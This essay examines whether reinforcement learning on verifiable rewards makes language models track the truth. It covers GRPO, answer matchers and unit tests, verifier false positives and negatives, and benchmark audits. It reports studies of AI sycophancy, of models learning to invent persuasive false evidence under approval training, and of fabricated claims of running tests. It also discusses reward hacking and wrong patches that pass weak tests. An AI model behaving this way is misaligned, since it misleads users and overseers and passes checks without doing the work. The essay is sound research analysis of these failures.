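# Does reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards make language models track the truth?

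## What verifiable rewards are, and what it means to track the truth

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by having a program check each output, usually against a known answer or a set of tests, and using the result as the reward. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where outputs are easy to check, and to train the "reasoning models" that write out long working before they answer. Older methods reward outputs that people like. Rewarding correct answers seems like it should make a model more truthful than rewarding popular ones, and researchers have been testing whether it does since 2024. Understanding their results requires knowing how the training works and having a definition of "tracking the truth" that excludes models that are right by luck or that just tell people what they want to hear.

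### From predicting text to earning rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they feed a neural network an enormous amount of writing and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability it gives each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Formally, they minimise −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The sum has no term for whether a sentence is true. The network learns many facts because they help it predict text, and it learns common mistakes for the same reason.

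Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers usually fine-tune the model to imitate example answers, then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. In the older method, the score is an approval reward, based on people's ratings or a model's predictions of them. People can't rate millions of outputs by hand, so raters compare a limited number of pairs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer in a pair the raters would prefer. Those predictions then supply the scores for training the language model, so correctness affects the score only as far as raters notice it and care about it.

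Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the usual reinforcement learning objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues named the method in November 2024 in *Tülu 3*, the technical report on a family of open models. They applied it last, after fine-tuning and preference training. They did not present the idea as wholly new, since earlier work had already rewarded models for matching answers in mathematics and used feedback from running code. In their smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, RLVR raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 84.3 to 87.6 percent. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward gave noisier and generally worse results.

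Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm now common in RLVR, is a little older than the name "RLVR". *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it in February 2024, but used a trained reward model to score outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek combined GRPO with verifiable rewards on a large scale in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that went from pretraining to RLVR with no fine-tuning in between. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. A journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), followed that September.

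R1, the model DeepSeek built for general use, had more mixed training than R1-Zero. Its last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400, because longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. The preferences behind the helpfulness reward came from an earlier DeepSeek model that judged pairs of responses, not directly from people. Finished models have usually trained on both verifiable and preference rewards, so if one flatters a user or invents a source, we can't tell from the behaviour alone which reward caused it. Finding out requires experiments that vary one reward and hold the rest fixed.

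### The reward and the update

Write q for a question, y for its known answer and o for the model's whole output, working included. In its usual form the reward is

R(o, y) = 1 if the answer extracted from o matches y, and 0 otherwise.

Training searches for the parameters θ that maximise the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[R(o, y)],

where the average runs over the question-and-answer pairs in the training set and over the outputs that the model with parameters θ produces for each question. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out both formulas in this way. Since R is always one or zero, J(θ) is just the probability that the model's output on a random training question passes the check. The objective has no other term for truth.

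Real systems modify this scheme slightly. Lambert and colleagues gave a reward of 10 instead of 1 for a correct answer, and subtracted a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its starting point. DeepSeek added a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for putting the reasoning between designated tags.

One step of GRPO goes as follows. The model answers the same question several times. The verifier scores each answer, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each one by comparing it with the rest of the group:

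Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i. The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits the effect of any one update, and a penalty for straying from a reference copy of the model often does some of the same work.

If two of eight samples are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.75 for each correct sample and −0.25 for each wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero, and the algorithm moves probability away from the six wrong samples and towards the two correct ones. R1-Zero's training repeated this calculation with 16 samples for each of 32 questions at every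 step, for 10,400 steps.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. If seven of the eight samples had been correct, each would have received only +0.38, and the single failure would have received −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal. The model therefore learns from questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

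When the reward comes only at the end of an output, as Shao and colleagues describe, every token in that output receives the same advantage. If one of the two correct samples makes a mistake in its fourth line and recovers by luck in its ninth, the update reinforces the mistake along with everything else. "Correct" here means accepted by the verifier, so a wrong answer that the verifier accepted would also get +1.73.

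### What a verifier reads and what it ignores

Much therefore depends on the checking program. The simplest kind, an answer matcher, extracts a final answer and compares it with a key. For GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues compared the last number in the output with the stored answer. For harder competition problems they used a more forgiving scheme, since a model may write the same quantity in several ways. DeepSeek had the model put its answer in a box so that the program could find it. A matcher doesn't check the working, so a sound derivation and a confused one get the same reward if they end on the same number. DeepSeek left the working unchecked deliberately, so that the model would be free to find ways of reasoning that people would not have shown it.

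For programming tasks, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The tests check only the program's behaviour on those inputs, so a sorting function that works only on the tested lists passes just like one that works on every list. They don't check what the model writes about its program, such as a comment claiming that the function handles empty lists.

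A proof checker is far stricter. Proof assistants such as Isabelle, which Shao and colleagues used to test their pretrained model, accept a proof only if every step follows by formal rules from what precedes it. A proof with an invalid step is rejected even if its conclusion is true. But the checker does not test whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, so a model can translate a hard conjecture into a trivial formula and still have its proof accepted. Nor does it check any prose explanation given alongside the proof.

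Each kind of verifier can accept a wrong output (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative), and how often it does so has to be measured. But even a verifier that makes no errors may be checking something other than truth. Lambert and colleagues assembled 29,946 prompts for RLVR. Exactly half were mathematics problems, and the other half asked the model to obey a constraint that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words. An essay full of falsehoods can meet that constraint, so a reward can be verifiable without depending on whether the output is true.

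### Two tests for tracking the truth

Being right is not enough to track the truth either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who flips a coin, is confident for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right. A subtler case comes from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara. Travellers looking for water on a hot day see a mirage, walk to the spot, and find water there under a rock. Their belief was true and they had some reason for it, but they would have believed the same thing if the ground had been dry.

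Robert Nozick based a theory of knowledge on this idea in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his account, a person knows a proposition when it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the last two conditions concern possible situations close to the actual one, and that the belief "tracks" the truth across them.

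The same idea gives a definition that experimenters can apply to a language model. A model tracks the truth on a subject if its claims change when the facts change, and do not change when only the opinion of its audience or grader does. To test the first condition, experimenters can alter a number in a word problem, or break a program that used to work, and check whether the model's claim changes to match. To test the second, they can leave the problem alone and change only what the audience or grader seems to think, for instance by having the user say they got 40, and check that the model's claim stays the same.

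Strictly speaking, Nozick's conditionals already cover the opinion test, since a situation that differs only in what the judge believes is a close one. The test is still worth stating separately because of one particular failure, the human-belief simulator, which is a model that says what a human judge would believe, whether or not it is true. Such a model gives different answers from a truth-tracker only where the judge is mistaken. It even passes the fact test when the judge is competent, because a competent judge's opinion changes with the facts.

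The opinion test works best on questions that the model can settle for itself, because a judge's opinion can be evidence, and a model that reconsiders when an expert objects may be right to do so. The fact test works best when the facts are in the prompt, where experimenters can change them. They can't change facts about the world that a model recalls from training, such as the capital of Australia, so for those they have to compare the model's answers across many questions.

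Most epistemologists now reject Nozick's claim that a person knows p only if they would not believe p if p were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the main reason. George can see his hands and knows he has them. But if he were the handless victim of a deceiving demon, he would still believe he wasn't, so by Nozick's condition he doesn't know that he isn't. It is hard to accept that George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't a handless victim. One popular replacement is safety, which requires that p not be false in nearby situations where the person believes it. This dispute is about what counts as knowledge, and its outcome doesn't affect whether a model's answers follow the facts.

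An objection by Saul Kripke bears more directly on experiments. Henry is in a county full of fake barn fronts and looks at a real barn. Suppose that real barns there are always red and fakes are always green, but Henry doesn't know this. His belief that he sees a red barn passes Nozick's test, because he would not have believed it in front of a fake, even though he cannot tell a real barn from a painted front. A model could pass a fact test in the same way, by relying on a feature that matched the truth in every case the experimenters tried. A pass is stronger evidence of tracking the truth when the experimenters have varied the facts in several unrelated ways.

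### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Accuracy, calibration and honesty are easy to mistake for truth-tracking. Accuracy is the share of a model's claims that are true. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90 percent confidence are true. A model is honest if its reports match its internal beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. Its internal beliefs are what its internal state represents as true, so far as anyone can measure that.

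Suppose two models review the same 100 software patches, 90 of which work. Model A answers "it works, 90 percent confident" every time, and its internal state represents only that most patches work. A is 90 percent accurate, perfectly calibrated and honest, but it doesn't track whether a patch works, because its answer would stay the same if the patch were broken. Model B inspects the code, and its internal state correctly represents which patches work. But it reports the opinion a human reviewer has noted beside each patch, and the reviewer is right about 95 of them. B is more accurate than A, but in five cases it reports the opposite of what it believes. It fails the opinion test on every patch because its answer depends on the reviewer's opinion. If B had instead misread the code and reported what it believed, it would have been honest but wrong.

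When B says that a broken patch works, it also produces a hallucination, which is a plausible but false or unsupported statement presented as fact. If B adds that it ran the test suite when it ran nothing, that claim is a fabrication, meaning a hallucination about the model's own work. It is a fabrication even if B is right that the patch works. A verifier that scores only B's verdict on the patch gives the same reward whether or not the answer includes the false claim about testing.

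## The argument that checked rewards favour truth over approval

The case for checked rewards began as an objection to teaching by example. In April 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, gave a public lecture at Berkeley on why language models make things up. The recording is in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman treated a pretrained network as a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the network to turn those facts into answers. One fine-tuning example might ask for the genre of *Star Wars* and give the answer "sci-fi". The network already has that fact, so it learns to state it. Another might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the answer "Solo". If the film wasn't in the pretraining data, this correct example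 teaches the network to make up answers. The people who write the examples can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the network holds.

Yoav Goldberg made the argument in more detail the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). Under reinforcement learning, a made-up answer will sometimes be right by luck, and the model may pick up the habit of making up answers for a while. But most made-up answers are wrong, so Goldberg expected them to score badly in the long run and the model to learn to rely on what it knows or abstain. A model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so he suggested teaching the phrase by example first, then giving a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low score for abstaining and a strongly negative score for a wrong answer. He warned that this is hard to get right, because the model may learn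 to abstain too often.

Schulman similarly argued that examples can show a model how to express uncertainty or question a premise, but reinforcement learning has to teach it when to do so. That can only work if the model has some internal indication of whether it knows the answer. Schulman thought that models do have one, at least for simple questions.

Readers of Goldberg's note raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning all of a network's parameters might store the new fact, as pretraining does, so the "Solo" example would do no harm. The other came from OpenAI's data on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, where models trained only to imitate examples hallucinated less than models also trained with reinforcement learning. A third commenter replied that this gap appeared only in the largest model. The InstructGPT data weaken the claim that reinforcement learning reduces hallucination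 whatever the reward. But InstructGPT's reward came from human ratings, so the data don't show what happens when answers are scored against a known correct answer.

Schulman had the same worry about ratings. He said that training on human feedback rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". In a conference talk later that year, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Goldberg had already proposed a way to remove one of these approximations. A separate model would compare each answer with a reference answer and judge whether the two mean the same thing, so nobody would have to rate answers during training. His proposal is close to the answer matchers that developers now use in RLVR, and he made it more than a year before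 RLVR had its name.

### Rewards from consequences

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made a broader version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They contrasted rewards grounded in a system's experience of its environment with rewards from "human prejudgement", where a person judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. Rating a cake recipe by reading it is prejudgement, but a human opinion can also be a grounded reward if it comes after the result, such as when someone eats the cake and says it is dry.

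Prejudgement also limits what a system can learn, because a strategy that raters don't recognise as good earns no reward, even if it would have worked well. Silver and Sutton mainly argued that grounded rewards would bring new capabilities, which is a different claim from Goldberg's. A system can discover an excellent strategy without describing it truthfully, and a reward that measures only how well the strategy works is the same whether or not the description is true.

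### What approval pays for

Checked rewards have an advantage over approval, beyond cost, only if people sometimes approve of false answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gathered the first broad evidence that they do. They studied sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with their mistakes. Like the opinion test, their tests on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta changed only the user's view. When a user suggested a wrong answer but added that they really weren't sure, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. In another test, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

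To find out whether human ratings encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. The labels covered 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percent. Truthfulness also helped, so the raters rewarded both truth and agreement, which matters only when the two conflict.

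Sharma and colleagues then tested cases where truth and approval conflict. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote responses that either corrected the user or agreed persuasively with the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable response higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time.

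One of their experiments changed only the scorer. A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each misconception, and the researchers kept whichever response the scorer ranked highest. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model ranked a sycophantic response highest about 75 percent of the time. An idealised scorer that always ranked truthful responses above sycophantic ones still selected a sycophantic one about 25 percent of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 corrected the user. The better scorer made a large difference, but it could only select from what the model wrote. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, since it can only reinforce answers the model produces.

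Training gave more mixed results than picking the best of many responses. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy increased and others did not, and the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tracked sycophancy across 13 saved versions of open models, from pretraining to release. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent after pretraining but present in every later version. When the user suggested another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Some of those versions had been fine-tuned on examples but had not yet had any preference training. A developer who replaces an approval reward with a verifier may therefore still have a model that gives in to users,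 because it learned to do so by imitation.

### Persuasive errors

Besides agreeing with users, a model can win their approval by arguing well for a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether approval training teaches this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on approval rewards. In their main task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. They trained one version on a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments, and another on one built from people's preferences between general chatbot responses. They then paid 35 people to read the passage and the argument and decide within three minutes which answer was right.

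Approval rose by 6.0 percent with the specialised reward model and 9.4 percent with the general one, while correctness barely improved. More worryingly, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose after training from 41.0 to 65.1 percent in the specialised set-up and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent in the general one. Before training, the model often contradicted itself or gave irrelevant evidence when it was wrong. The trained models argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence, including statistics.

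In a second task, ten students judged computer programs, and approval training again made errors harder to catch. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent, even though they spent slightly longer on each one and wrote slightly more tests. For one problem, the trained model's wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test suite. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3 percent of the suite.

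For the programming task, Wen and colleagues gave the model a reward of 1 for passing the two easiest tests in the suite and 0 otherwise. They meant this to stand in for human judgment, because they had found that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests. The reward agreed with their evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other. But no person's approval went into it, so it was also a verifiable reward with a very weak verifier. The programming result is therefore evidence that a bad check can teach a model to make persuasive errors, just as approval can.

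In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded the model only for a correct answer or a program that passed the whole test suite. Correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less than it had with the other rewards. This direct comparison of the two kinds of reward favours the checked one. But the checked reward didn't depend on the model's arguments, so it gave the model no incentive to make them either persuasive or sound. On the reading questions, evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

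These numbers may be unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. One possible problem is visible in the original paper, where the summary of the training data lists the question and answer options as the model's input but not the passage. If the model couldn't see the passage, it had no evidence to quote, and inventing some was one of the few ways it could make an argument look good. The comparison in the appendix presumably used the same code, so the same doubts apply to it.

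Chandna and colleagues did not dispute that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and other evidence supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after approval training. The share of its responses with the top rating rose to more than 80 percent, but misleading language also became more common. On political questions, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8 percent and unverified claims by 4.2 percent. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a case in a released product, GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering. There is good evidence that approval sometimes rewards falsehood, but the size of the effect that Wen and colleagues reported is not well supported.

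### The human-belief simulator

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Its operators train it to tell them whether the diamond is still there, using cases where they know the answer. The system can do equally well in training by reporting what it internally represents about the diamond or by acting as a human-belief simulator, which works out what a person watching the cameras would conclude. The two methods give the same answers whenever the cameras show the truth, which includes every case the operators can label correctly. They differ when a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, which is when the operators most need a true answer.

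The choice of reward affects whether training favours truth or approval. Suppose, for example, that human judges are wrong about 10 out of 100 questions. A truth-tracker answers all 100 correctly, while a simulator always gives the judges' answer. Each answer the scorer accepts earns one point.

| Source of the points | Truth-tracker | Human-belief simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The judges' approval | 90 | 100 |
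| A correct key | 100 | 90 |
| A key that repeats 5 of the judges' 10 errors | 95 | 95 |
| A key that repeats all 10 errors | 90 | 100 |

The simulator scores higher than the truth-tracker when the reward is approval, and a correct key reverses their scores. If the people who wrote the key share all the judges' misconceptions, using the key is no better than asking the judges. In general, if the key repeats k of the judges' 10 errors, the truth-tracker scores 100 − k points and the simulator scores 90 + k, so the truth-tracker scores higher only if k is less than 5.

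The key's overall accuracy matters less than which errors it contains. If a key that is 95 percent accurate has five typing mistakes, all among the 90 questions that the judges get right, each model loses five points and the truth-tracker stays ten ahead. If the judges share the key's five errors, the truth-tracker loses its whole lead.

In the example, the two models give the same answers to 90 of the questions, so any difference in their rewards must come from the other ten. Suppose a model in training answers one of those ten questions eight times, and seven of its answers repeat the judges' mistake. If the reward is the judges' approval, scored as one or zero, GRPO gives the single correct answer an advantage of −2.65 and makes it less likely. With a correct key, the same answer gets +2.65. If all eight answers repeat the mistake, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing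 from them even with a perfect key.

Besides a correct answer key, the training set therefore needs questions that people would get wrong and the model sometimes gets right. Simple arithmetic does little to separate a model that tracks the truth from one that simulates the judges, because the judges can do the sums. Hard competition problems work much better, since most people who glanced at a solution couldn't tell whether it was right.

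### Five premises

The example assumes that the model is already either a truth-tracker or a simulator, and it counts only answers that someone checks. To get from there to a model whose claims track the truth in general, five things have to be true:

1. The check agrees with the truth.
2. The best-paid policy is to say what one takes to be true and to admit ignorance.
3. Habits learned on checked answers carry over to unchecked claims.
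4. The model comes to aim at correctness and not at the grader's verdict.
5. What the model believes, it reports.

The table covers Premise 1, which can fail because of missing tests and badly written matchers as well as shared misconceptions. Premise 2 can fail even when the answer key is perfect. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn zero, an unsure model can gain reward by guessing but can't lose any, which is why Goldberg wanted abstention to have its own score.

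Developers need premise 3 because they can check far less than they want to know. Users ask about mathematics and code, but also about medicine, history and what the model itself has just done.

Premise 4 is harder to test. While the check is perfect, a model that aims at correct answers and a model that aims at whatever the grader accepts give the same outputs and earn the same rewards, so we can't tell from the rewards alone which one training has produced. The two behave differently once the grader makes a mistake that the model can predict. A model that aims at the grader's verdict is like the human-belief simulator, except that it predicts what a program or an answer key will accept instead of what a person will believe.

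A model that aims at correct answers and finds them can still misreport its beliefs, so premise 5 is a separate requirement. A model that invents a test run, like the patch reviewer described earlier, loses no reward if the reward depends only on the patch. Premises 1 and 4 together give a model reason to form accurate beliefs about what its grader checks, but they don't make it report those beliefs.

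The advocates rely on different premises. Silver and Sutton mainly need premise 1, read as the claim that the measured outcome is the one people want, because they are predicting what systems will be able to do. A system that designs an effective drug would fulfil their prediction even if it gave a false account of how it found the drug. They also rely less on premise 3, since they expect grounded rewards to spread well beyond mathematics and code.

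Goldberg relies openly on the first three premises. His scorer has to recognise made-up answers, his scores have to make abstention worthwhile, and what the model learns has to generalise to questions outside the training set. When he concludes that the model will come to rely on its internal knowledge, he also takes premises 4 and 5 for granted.

Schulman needs all five for the same reasons, and he was less sure of the first. He noted that raters often lack the information to verify a claim, and that a reward model trained on comparisons learns which of two answers people prefer but not how much more correct it is. He also pointed out that long answers are rarely just right or wrong. One may contain a single error in a hundred lines of code, and another may mislead even though every sentence is accurate. Replacing the raters with an answer key solves the problem of missing information, at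 least where a correct key exists. It helps much less with long answers, because a key usually covers only the final result.

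## What passing the check shows: errors of unit tests and answer matchers

Premise 1 requires the check to agree with the truth, and no verifier always does. A false positive rewards a wrong output, while a false negative withholds the reward for a correct one. A verifier that rejects many correct outputs may therefore still be reliable when it accepts an output.

### How a wrong output passes

Suppose a task asks for a function that identifies leap years, and the tests cover 1996, 2019 and 2024. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three. It is wrong about 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Adding tests for 2008 and 2015 wouldn't help, since the function gets those years right too. The expected outputs can also be wrong. If the test writer generated them with code that left out the century rule, a test for 1900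 would accept the faulty function and reject a correct one.

An answer matcher checks only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning can pass. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Two arithmetic errors can also offset each other, and a guess will often be right if the answer is yes or no or a small whole number. These outputs are false positives only if the developer wanted to reward sound reasoning and not just the right answer.

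Matchers can also mark answers incorrectly. A simple one may treat "0.5" as different from "1/2", or "180 minutes" as different from "3 hours". One that allows for rounding may accept a number that is close but wrong. Developers sometimes use a second language model as a judge instead, because it can recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers, but a judge can also accept text that contains no answer.

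### What a pass is worth

Let c be the share of a model's outputs on a task that are correct, t the rate at which correct outputs pass, and f the rate at which wrong outputs pass. Out of N outputs, cN are correct, and ctN of those pass. The other (1 − c)N are wrong, and (1 − c)fN of those pass. The share of passing outputs that are correct is therefore

P(correct | pass) = ct / (ct + (1 − c)f).

Suppose a fairly good verifier passes 95 percent of correct outputs (t = 0.95) and 10 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.10), and a model writes 2,000 outputs per task. On an easy task where 60 percent of the outputs are correct (c = 0.6), the verifier passes 1,140 of the 1,200 correct outputs and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 93 percent of the outputs that pass are correct. On a hard task where 5 percent are correct (c = 0.05), it passes 95 of the 100 correct outputs and 190 of the 1,900 wrong ones, so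 only 33 percent of the outputs that pass are correct.

| Outputs that are correct (c) | Passes that are correct if f = 0.10 | Passes that are correct if f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93% | 99% |
| 20% | 70% | 96% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% |

A pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f, which is 9.5 in the middle column. On the hard task, where c = 0.05, a pass raises the odds from 1:19 to only 1:2, so 33 percent of passes are correct. Halving t would lower that share to 20 percent. False negatives have this effect only when there are also false positives, because if f is zero, every pass is correct, however low t is.

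Training therefore rewards wrong answers most on hard tasks, and GRPO makes this worse by giving rare passes extra weight. If only one sample in a group passes on the hard task above, that sample is twice as likely to be wrong as right. This is a problem for the argument from checked rewards, because the questions that best separate a truth-tracker from a model that simulates human judges are hard ones, where a pass is the weakest evidence of truth.

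### Tests that accept wrong programs

HumanEval is a standard set of 164 programming problems. When the EvalPlus project expanded its tests 80-fold in 2023, models' measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9 percent, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. About 11 percent of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong.

EvalPlus did the same for MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks that researchers also use for training, raising the average number of tests per task from 3 to 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that about 15 percent of the samples that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang audited 2,821 programs that had earned rewards during training but failed the extra tests, and confirmed that only 48 percent were wrong. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct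 code, used inputs that the task ruled out, required a different convention or hit a resource limit, or the audit was inconclusive.

The errors were also concentrated in certain tasks, which an average value of f does not show. Before training, Zhang checked whether any of the untrained model's samples for a task passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and flagged the 77 of 250 training tasks where this happened as leaky. On those tasks, 46 percent of rewarded outputs later failed the extra tests, compared with 2 percent on the rest.

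Tests for larger programs have similar problems. SWE-bench takes real issues from open-source Python projects, asks a model for a patch, and runs the tests that accompanied the developers' fix. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reviewed 251 patches that had passed every test. Some were incorrect, and some changed files unrelated to the developers' fix. In other cases, the issue's description or comments contained the solution. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated new tests to find inputs on which a passing patch and the developers' fix behave differently. It also found that SWE-bench ran only the test files that the developers had modified, which significantly inflated scores.

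In a 2026 audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, Rajan used an automated attacker that repeatedly tried to find a wrong patch that would pass the tests. It succeeded on 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that experts had screened, and on at least 25 percent of those from R2E-Gym, another collection of coding tasks. These figures measure the share of tasks whose tests can pass a wrong patch. An honest attempt at a task would produce such a patch less often than a deliberate search for one.

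### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI's best-known findings about SWE-bench mostly concern false negatives. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4 percent of the 138.

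In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of one particular implementation. For example, the tests for a fix to the code-checking tool pylint import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, and the audit was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong patches.

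False negatives of this kind can still make a pass misleading. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require the parameter edit_only, which isn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter. An engineer who fully understood the problem but had never seen the later version would probably have failed.

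OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit, which covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1 percent. Most of the faults were again overly strict tests or missing requirements. Tests that would let an incomplete fix pass affected 4.1 percent of the tasks in the first review and 9.4 percent in the second. An informal audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the cases were unsolvable as written.

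The best models now pass 80.3 percent of these tasks and fail 19.7 percent. If 27.4 percent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed some broken ones. It could have done so because the tests were weak, because it guessed a hidden requirement correctly, or because it had memorized the original fix.

These audits are only indirect evidence about RLVR, because developers do not usually train on benchmarks. Companies rarely publish their training tests, which may be better or worse than those in benchmarks. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and a developer with many thousands of training tasks would struggle to match that. But a developer can discard any task that looks suspicious, whereas a public benchmark has to stay fixed so that scores are comparable.

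### Matchers and judges

The evidence for mathematics is more direct, because researchers have tested matchers on the question sets that developers use for training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran three rule-based matchers on a strong reasoning model's answers to questions from four such sets. More than 99 percent of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86 percent of correct answers on average, and as few as 78 percent on one of the harder sets. On general science questions, the share of correct answers accepted fell below 60 percent. "Correct" here means equivalent to the stored answer, so these results don't measure mistakes in the stored answers themselves.

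Answer matchers differ widely in how often they reject correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was a false negative. Over 307,420 verdicts, four widely used matchers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same inputs. Xin also found that one matcher accepted wrong answers because it allowed an error proportional to the size of the answer. It rejected off-by-one answers below 10,000 but accepted all of them from 10,000 up, so it would pass 12,346 when the answer was 12,345.

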